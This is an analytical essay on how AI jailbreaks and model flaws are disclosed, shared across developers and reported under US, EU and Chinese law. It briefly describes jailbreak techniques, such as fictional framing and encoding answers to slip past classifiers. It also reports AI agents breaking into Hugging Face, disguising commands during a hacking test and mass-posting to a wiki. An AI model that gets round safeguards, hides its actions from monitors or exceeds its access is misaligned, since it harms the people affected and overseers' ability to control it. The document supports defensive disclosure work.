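The line between behavioural issues and security vulnerabilities is also unclear. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural issue, but a predator might exploit a model's willingness to help with it. It lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, even though they may have no complete fix. Under a strict reading of the requirement for a feasible fix, an unfixable jailbreak would count as a behavioural issue and get weaker protection, even though publishing it could do lasting harm.

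An exception covers most of this gap by letting Transluce withhold information that would do more harm than good, especially when nobody could patch the affected systems, as with published weights. Transluce may also keep some attack prompts from the developer to test the fix later. It may give no advance notice to companies that offer researchers no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against them. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers well, but their users could be harmed if Transluce published a serious flaw before a fix was ready.

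### The terms developers apply to others and to themselves

AI developers now find flaws in other organisations' software as well as receiving reports about their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have published terms for both, and they give themselves much more control over disclosure when they find a flaw than they give people who report flaws to them.

| Company | Flaws it finds in other people's software | Flaws outsiders find in its ordinary software | Jailbreaks from its closed bounty |
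|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes after 30 or 45 days from 2027, or once a patch is out | The finder waits for written confirmation, with no deadline | The finder needs consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI | Usually waits for consent, with no deadline, but may publish without it | The finder stays quiet during the repair, then agrees a date | An NDA covers all findings |

When Anthropic reports a flaw to a software maintainer, it may extend the disclosure deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for a deadline of seven days, with a possible seven more. If the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic's policy is to contact an outside coordinator and then publish when the original deadline expires. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before releasing full technical details, so that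 people have time to install the patch.

Anthropic sets no date after which people who report software flaws to it may publish without its written confirmation. It says it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have that confirmation. It promises to do its best to finish promptly.

OpenAI is more consistent about deadlines, because it sets none in either direction. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI's models will probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix well. Open-ended timing is considerate towards maintainers, but Project Zero gave it up because vendors took too long to fix bugs.

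Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI may publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or if OpenAI considers disclosure essential to the public interest. It generally won't report flaws through other companies' bug bounties, so it avoids the confidentiality terms that often come with them. By contrast, participants in OpenAI's own bounty must keep details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release.

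There are good reasons to be more cautious about disclosing jailbreaks than software bugs. When Anthropic reports a bug in an open-source program, the maintainer can usually fix it, and users learn from the publication that they should install the new version. An AI developer may be unable to stop a jailbreak completely, so the prompt could still work when a fixed deadline arrives. Anthropic also has a person review each bug report before sending it, whereas AI developers receive many reports that are wrong or incomplete and need time to sort them.

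None of this justifies waiting indefinitely to disclose ordinary software flaws in the companies' own products. A faulty login check at Anthropic is the same kind of problem as one in somebody else's program, and Anthropic can often fix its own service faster. It is hard to defend giving a volunteer maintainer 30 days to fix a critical flaw while a large company sets itself no limit. Deadlines are useful because vendors don't control them, and Anthropic evidently accepts this when it reports flaws in other people's software.

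The companies could remove most of the inconsistency by giving people who report ordinary flaws the same deadlines and extensions that Anthropic gives maintainers. For a jailbreak, the deadline could apply only to the kind of general description Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. A developer that missed it would have to admit to an unfixed jailbreak, which would be embarrassing but give attackers little they could use.

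## Flaws that affect several developers at once

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, which makes disclosure more complicated than when one researcher reports a flaw to one company. The researcher has to decide which companies to tell, and a company that fixes the flaw early can leave its rivals' models exposed.

### Why one technique works on rival models

Some products share a flaw because they run on the same model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model can spread this way to dozens of products and services. A developer that hosts the model can repair it for all of them at once, but each company using it still has to check its own filters and permissions.

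Developers train their models separately but in similar ways. They use much of the same public text, then teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. These two aims conflict when a harmful request resembles a legitimate one, such as help with a novel. A technique that exploits this conflict can therefore work on several developers' models. Attackers can also develop a technique on a model with published weights, where nobody monitors them or suspends their accounts, and then try it on hosted models.

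An attack that works on one model may fail on the best-protected ones. In FAR.AI's tests, none of the combinations that broke Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, which is too strong for these models. Whether an attack transfers can also depend on the subject of the request. The HiddenLayer jailbreak that 0DIN scored worked on more models when the request was about methamphetamine than when it was about a nerve agent. Somebody therefore has to test each model before deciding which companies need the full details.

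### How a shared flaw complicates disclosure

Suppose eight companies have the same flaw, and each has a 90% chance of fixing it within 45 days. If these chances are independent, the chance that all eight finish in time is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. The finder will probably reach the deadline with at least one model still vulnerable. Publishing then would help people attack the slowest company's model, but waiting gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of the eight has a 2% chance of leaking the report, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will.

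If the first company to block a certain kind of jailbreak announces the fix, attackers know what to try on its rivals. A silent server-side fix reveals less, but people who already use the technique may move to another company's model. Even two services running the same model can be patched at different times. The 2023 attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT kept working through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI's patch.

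Software vendors with a shared flaw often agree to release their patches on the same day. AI developers have less reason to delay a fix, because they can make one without giving attackers a patch to study. It makes more sense for each company to fix its model as soon as it can, then wait for the others to do the same before saying anything in public.

This only works if all the companies know about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the NDAs in the closed bounties could keep the most powerful cross-model jailbreaks from the other companies that need to fix them. The developer that received the report could pass it on, but outsiders have seen little evidence that developers do so.

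### CERT/CC's case involving eight chatbots

A coordinator can warn all the affected developers. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two techniques that David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle reported. One used fictional scenarios to get past the safeguards, and the other switched between ordinary and forbidden questions. Almost identical wording worked on each product, which CERT/CC took as a sign that many AI systems share a weakness.

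Kuszmar's technique affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Liddle's affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC published its note on 25 April 2025, after contacting seven companies.

| Company | When CERT/CC told it | Days before publication | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
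| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

The list has no entry for Microsoft, although Copilot was among the affected products. CERT/CC doesn't explain the omission, or why X heard about the flaw a month after most of the others.

DeepSeek told CERT/CC that it would keep improving its safeguards, but it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It said the model had made up the "internal parameters" and system prompt shown in the example, so no real information had leaked. CERT/CC's entry for DeepSeek lists the company as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although DeepSeek hadn't denied that the jailbreak worked and the main text of the same note includes it among the affected products. The contradiction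 probably arose because CERT/CC was using a status field meant for software vulnerabilities, and DeepSeek had said the jailbreak wasn't one.

CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement. Other companies may have fixed the problem without commenting publicly. Readers can't tell which companies did so, when, or whether anyone tested the fixes.

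The public note describes each technique in a few sentences, without complete prompts. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought that the number of affected systems increased the risk. Information about fixes, which the note lacks, would have been more useful to customers choosing between chatbots than the description of the techniques.

Three months earlier, CERT/CC had handled another jailbreak reported by Kuszmar, which affected one company. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC's note on that jailbreak, includes a statement in which OpenAI thanked the reporter and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust. OpenAI provided no such statement for the shared flaw, though Cullen wrote both notes. Each company may feel less pressure to answer for a flaw that seven others also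 have, but two cases can't show that companies respond less when rivals have the same problem.

### What the coordinating bodies do with a report

CERT/CC receives reports through a platform called VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts review AI reports with the AI Security Incident Response Team, a group at the same institute. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built products on those developers' models. They can also issue CVEs and public notes.

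Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the institute's threat analysis and advised the FLARE-AI project, argues that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors have the same one. CERT/CC can check, but it can't make a company reply. The university doesn't say how many AI flaws it has handled.

The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a private way to warn one another. Before it had a formal agreement, it helped notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. All its members then signed the agreement described in its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025). It lets them share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as likely attackers, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

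Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers only members. It also focuses on risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. It clearly covers a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, but probably not one that makes several chatbots produce hate speech.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety measures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and hacking that could have good or bad uses. The update didn't give the number of flaws shared, companies contributing or repairs that followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Annual totals would help outsiders judge the agreement without giving attackers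 anything useful.

The Forum also plans to try sharing information with companies that aren't members, starting with other leading AI developers. This would matter a great deal for shared flaws, because attackers can still exploit them at any company that wasn't warned. In May 2026, more than a year after its members signed the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

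The US government has a clearinghouse too, but it deals mainly with ordinary software vulnerabilities. An executive order of 2 June 2026, quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies and voluntary help from industry. Its job is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check findings, and help prioritise and distribute patches. The order was a response to the large number of bugs that AI can now find, and the quoted instructions don't mention jailbreaks.

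The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle in July and said it had already begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work and doesn't order companies to fix flaws. Anthropic was expected to take part.

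A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris said it could be useful if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But Gold Eagle receives reports through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, and she warned that CERT/CC didn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months without more funding. CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle, was already handling 360 to 400 vulnerability cases at a time (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

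Gold Eagle could therefore slow the handling of jailbreak reports if the same analysts also have to deal with thousands of software bugs. Several industry groups have also set up their own centres for coordinating software flaws. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs one of them, told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's going to be some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

### Sending one report through FLARE-AI

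FLARE-AI is meant to take that work off the person reporting an AI flaw. A researcher who has found a jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from two chatbots would first answer questions on a form about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the normal process stops, and the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material.

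The researcher answers no, yes and no. The form then shows questions about malicious use and omits those that apply only to incidents. After the researcher selects the two chatbots, the form links to the policies the jailbreak may violate. Only six fields are required, but someone with more time and evidence can fill in up to 30.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can interpret it. A developer's system could then find the model's name and sort the report without anyone copying the name from an email. FLARE-AI uses the same labels to suggest recipients, such as the two developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI failures.

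The researcher chooses who gets the report, and the system is designed to send it through each recipient's software interface or official email address. The researcher can also download the file and send it themselves. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to keep no copy by default, and people who only want to create a file don't have to identify themselves.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that without this, reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. But FLARE-AI doesn't test other models for the flaw. If the researcher tried only two chatbots, other developers may not hear about it unless CERT/CC or another recipient investigates further.

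When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was still a demo and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. VINCE is one of the channels it connects to. Zhu and colleagues did not say how many reports it had handled, and it was too early to tell how many people would use it.

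Before releasing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use its form to enter real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers could use the form, but they ran into problems such as confusing terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to find out whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or gets flaws fixed faster.

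### The proposal for an independent clearinghouse

Even if FLARE-AI delivers a report to every affected company, none of them has to act on it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports to the people affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse that would stay involved until the finder can publish.

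Users and researchers could submit jailbreaks throughout the year, once the clearinghouse had verified their identity. They would agree to keep the dangerous details secret, but they would not have to stay silent forever. Staff would grade each jailbreak on a standard scale written with input from all the leading developers. Outside specialists would check answers that seemed dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

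The clearinghouse would tell all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. This would begin an embargo limited to the time needed for a reasonable repair. Meanwhile, it could help the developers share defences, for instance by securely hosting examples of the attack for training classifiers. The research on rapid response suggests that even a few examples could help a lot.

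After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe these were and how long the repairs took.

In the 2025 case, a clearinghouse following these rules would have notified X and OpenAI on the same day. It would also have published how long each company took to fix the jailbreaks, which CERT/CC's note omitted. These repair times could be the most useful statistics, as long as the clearinghouse uses the same test for every company to decide when a jailbreak is fixed. Counts of jailbreaks could mislead, because a company that invites thousands of people to attack its model will probably receive more reports than one whose model few people test.

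### Whether a clearinghouse could work

Such a body would hold many working jailbreaks, so criminals and foreign governments would have good reason to break in. Moussouris raised the same problem about VINCE, which stores unpatched software flaws. She called it a "juicy target" because a hacker could get them all in one place. Stolen jailbreaks might be even easier to use, because a thief could paste a prompt into a chatbot without writing any attack code.

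Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the same danger and reduce it by not storing reports centrally. A clearinghouse would have to store prompts so that its staff could grade them and test repairs. But it could keep them on computers with no internet connection, delete harmful answers after grading, and send each developer only the prompts that work on its own models. Developers, bounty platforms and members of the Frontier Model Forum already hold collections of jailbreaks, so a clearinghouse would add another target to several existing ones. The danger is a good reason to limit what a clearinghouse stores, but not a strong reason to reject the idea.

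Companies may also be reluctant to help their rivals, since a developer that has spent heavily on safeguards gains little by explaining them to a competitor with weak ones. The clearinghouse could learn about attacks with less cooperation from developers, because outside researchers could report them directly. But it would still need developers to respond, and CERT/CC's experience in 2025 is discouraging.

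Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars have warned that a plaintiff could use a company's record of a risk as evidence of negligence. A dated report from a clearinghouse would create such a record even if the company ignored it. This risk would give developers less reason to ignore reports, but it might also make them unwilling to join. The clearinghouse could get around this by accepting reports about every leading model and publishing response times for all companies, including those that don't join.

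Funding the clearinghouse is harder, because if developers fund the bounties, one that dislikes its grades could threaten to leave. Fixed contributions agreed several years in advance would make the clearinghouse less vulnerable to this pressure, and governments or charities could pay its staff.

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, which can make their lawyers nervous about exchanging any information. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year defining what its members could share and setting up legal protections. The Forum itself now judges that its system ensures antitrust compliance, and its members were confident enough to exchange jailbreaks.

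A US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies some antitrust and liability protection when they share information about cyber threats. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The firm suggested that contracts might provide some protection if the law lapsed. A jailbreak that makes a model attack computers looks like a cyber threat under the law, but it is less clear that one that produces instructions for making a pathogen would count.

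An independent clearinghouse could lower the antitrust risk because rivals wouldn't have to talk to each other. It could send each company the results for its own models without revealing a competitor's products or release plans. The shared bounty would need more care because competitors would jointly decide what to pay researchers.

A clearinghouse can't deliver a fix to copies of a published model that people have already downloaded. But a jailbreak matters less for these copies, because someone who has the weights can often train the model further until it stops refusing. The greater danger of publishing a technique that works on several developers' models is that people will use it on more capable hosted ones.

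The clearinghouse should therefore base the embargo on how long it takes to fix the hosted models. It should also warn companies that run published models on their own servers, because they can add safeguard classifiers even if they can't retrain the model. After the embargo, it could publish a general description and keep the full prompt secret as long as the prompt gets dangerous answers from downloaded copies. The developer of a published model can still use the report to train its next model to resist the technique before releasing the weights.

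## Legal duties to report and legal protection for researchers

Several governments now require AI developers to report certain safety failures, although joining a clearinghouse is voluntary. Whether these laws cover an exploit depends mostly on whether it has already hurt someone. Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a hosted model to give accurate instructions for making a biological weapon, and emails the developer. The developer's staff reproduce the jailbreak, search their logs and find no sign that anyone else has used it.

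### California's 15-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

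1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

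A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

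The researcher's jailbreak may well create such a risk, but the developer doesn't have to report it. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, but it concerns a model that deceives its developer, and in a jailbreak a person deceives the model. That distinction is less clear if the jailbreak makes the model encode its answers so that a classifier misses them. Even then, the developer could reasonably argue that the user was responsible for the deception.

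The fourth kind of critical safety incident matters more for agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so the intrusion would not have qualified on harm alone. But METR found that some agents had disguised their commands during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether those small experiments showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

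SB 53 is stricter than the CJS scale about comparisons with other tools. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't dismiss weapons instructions by showing that a rival's model gives them too. Anthropic used the same kind of comparison to argue that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor.

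Two other rules could affect the developer in the example. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so advertising the safeguards as unbroken after staff had reproduced the jailbreak would be risky. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the framework promises to act on serious jailbreaks, failing to act on this one could break the law, even though not disclosing it would be legal.

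### New York's 72-hour rule

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers similar models and incidents. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) calls the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident identical to SB 53's. Gluck's summary includes property loss in the third kind of incident, but SB 53's enacted reporting rule doesn't. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also describes New York's version of this third kind as requiring death or bodily injury. A model escaping control and stealing money would therefore qualify only if the losses were enormous or the model had deceived its developer in a dangerous enough way.

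Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that period can start earlier than in California. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, it starts once a developer either determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. If staff reach a reasonable belief on 1 March and confirm it on 10 March, their report to New York is due by 4 March. In California, the developer might argue that it only discovered the incident on 10 March, which would give it until 25 March.

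OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that staff base their report to the authorities on what they learn while investigating and repairing an incident. If they have only 72 hours to report, they will often have to file before finishing either the investigation or the repair. Both states allow developers to amend a report later.

In both states, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a failure to report, and in New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only developers with revenue above $500 million face these penalties, although smaller developers that train such large models must also report. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit may be the stronger deterrent. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New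 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

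A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the code and that the deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

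An unused jailbreak isn't a serious incident under the Act or the code. The AI Office could still learn of one indirectly, because signatories to the code are expected to update the safety report they have filed on a model when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. OpenAI records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop being valid. The discovery of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily be one of them.

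The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as apps and connected devices, and its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

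These rules could apply to a prompt injection that attackers are using to steal files through a desktop assistant. They would not have required a report about EchoLeak, despite its CVSS score of 9.3, because Microsoft knew of nobody who had exploited it. The researcher's jailbreak is also unexploited, and the law's definition of a vulnerability probably doesn't cover a model that gives weapons instructions. The law may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because it covers online services mainly where a product depends on them. Manufacturers and researchers may report unexploited vulnerabilities voluntarily.

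If a prompt injection has leaked personal data, the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, may also require the company to tell a data protection regulator within 72 hours.

### China

China's rules come closest to requiring providers to report a jailbreak that nobody has misused. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Article 14 of the country's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to promptly remove unlawful content, adjust or retrain the model where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. They must also report users who misuse the service. If the researcher's test made a Chinese chatbot produce weapons instructions, the answer would probably be unlawful content, so the provider would have to report it even though nobody was hurt.

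These measures were designed to control information, not to address catastrophic risks. A provider might have to file the same kind of report for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as for a dangerous one. Many such reports could make the dangerous jailbreaks harder to spot.

Under separate rules from 2021, makers of network products have two days to report a vulnerability to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A prompt injection that depends on faulty software would probably count as a vulnerability, but it is less clear that a jailbreak would. The rules also generally bar people who find vulnerabilities from publishing them before there is a fix, or from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in China could therefore tell Anthropic about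 a vulnerability in Claude, but might break the law by telling CERT/CC.

### If someone uses the jailbreak

The next table shows how the developer's duties would change if someone used the researcher's jailbreak in an attack. It assumes that a person carries out the attack and that the developer knows its model helped. The answers are interpretations and not settled law.

| Rules | Nobody has misused it | A stranger gets the instructions but hurts nobody | An attack kills three people | An attack kills 60 people |
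|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | Probably no report | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No report | No report | Probably no report | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No report | Probably no report | 10 days | 10 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| China's generative AI measures | Probably a prompt report | Prompt report | Prompt report | Prompt report |

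In California and New York, the 24-hour rule would also apply if more people were in imminent danger.

An attack that kills three people probably falls outside both American laws, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and the developer hasn't lost control of the model. The police would investigate, but the developer would have no duty under these laws to tell the state that its model had helped.

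A high threshold keeps officials from having to read thousands of minor reports. FAR.AI's testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 alone, and a small state office couldn't cope if developers had to report every jailbreak. But under the present rules, officials learn about the most dangerous jailbreaks only after a disaster. Legislators could require developers to report a universal jailbreak once their staff confirm that it gets the model to help with weapons that could kill many people, and let them report variants of one technique together. The report could describe the technique and the fix without including the prompt.

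### Telling the public

Even when the law requires a report, the public may never see it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials may share the reports with other government bodies, but neither law requires officials to warn users or rival developers. Each state will publish anonymised, combined figures once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by arguing that publishing a report could endanger people or hinder the response to the incident. As with the secrecy terms in bounties, this is a better reason to withhold a working jailbreak than to hide that an incident took place.

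Reports under the EU code also go to officials. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell affected users as well when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability and, where necessary, to explain how users can protect themselves.

Public reports therefore depend mostly on voluntary promises. OpenAI made such a promise after its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept quiet about them. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It had signed the EU code, which sets a standard for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the posts didn't clearly fit either category.

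OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September 2026, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Misalignment here means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Any employee can flag a suspected case, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

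| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving other organisations | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security concerns, legal duties and disclosure agreements can delay the details. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them.

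These targets are much shorter than the 90 days common for software flaws, but the cases that matter most to outsiders will probably fall in the track with no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face intrusion would have had no deadline because it was complex and involved another company. How quickly a case is disclosed also depends on how soon somebody notices and flags it. The earliest of the six incidents was in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI described it.

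The framework probably doesn't cover the researcher's jailbreak either, because a person deliberately caused the model's behaviour. Google made a broader promise in a 2025 safety framework quoted by the Future of Life Institute. It said it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An unfixed universal jailbreak might leave such a risk unmitigated, but Google would decide whether it did.

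### The legal risks of testing a model

The researcher in the example has also taken a risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, whatever the motive. The most likely consequence is a suspended account, which can end a research project. When government scientists tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, the company switched off bans for them, but independent researchers can't count on the same exemption.

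Criminal charges are less likely. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This helps someone who types hostile prompts into their own account, but much less if a prompt injection opens another customer's files.

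Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also focuses on finding security flaws, so someone testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers or encourages self-harm can't be sure it applies.

Copyright law may also be a problem, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office, which oversees exemptions, has supported one for good-faith security research. In 2024 it recommended against a further exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not from the copyright rule. If that is right, a promise from developers would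 help researchers more than a change in copyright law.

### Safe harbours and their limits

Many companies promise not to take legal action over ordinary security research done in good faith. In the February 2025 version of its disclosure policy, Anthropic made this promise to people who research and report vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its rules. They must avoid harming users, do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists, and not demand payment as a condition of reporting it. They must also comply with all applicable laws and not live in a country under US sanctions.

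The policy didn't clearly protect the researcher in the example, because it excluded red-teaming and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. The same page invited reports of jailbreaks by email, but gave no clear assurance that the testing behind those reports was protected. Anthropic seems unlikely to sue over such a report, but a cautious university lawyer might want explicit protection.

Even a researcher who is covered gets limited protection. Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and it promises only not to take legal action, so it could still close the researcher's account. Its promise also can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose data the test exposed.

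California's SB 53 does little to help outside researchers, because its whistleblower rules protect a developer's own employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Gluck notes that New York's RAISE Act doesn't address whistleblowers. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to either state, but they have to explain why the event qualifies, and an unused jailbreak probably doesn't qualify.

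In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies with an interest in avoiding criticism wouldn't choose who gets protection.

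Bounty platforms have begun to offer standard wording for the legal protection of researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research, separate from its older one for security testing. A company that adopts it authorises the research and agrees not to take legal action over it. Researchers get clearer terms, but only at companies that adopt it.

The EU code contains a stronger commitment for a smaller group. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them by legal or technical means, such as lawsuits or account bans, if they follow certain conditions. Someone outside this group who finds a jailbreak by chance doesn't get the same protection.

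The simplest improvement would be for each developer to extend its existing safe harbour to jailbreaks sent to its official address, and to promise not to close accounts over testing that follows published rules. The safe harbour could still exclude people who use or share the dangerous answers they obtain. The main difficulty is that a criminal might claim to be a researcher after getting caught. Developers could reduce this risk by asking people to register before testing the most dangerous subjects, or by protecting only those who report promptly.

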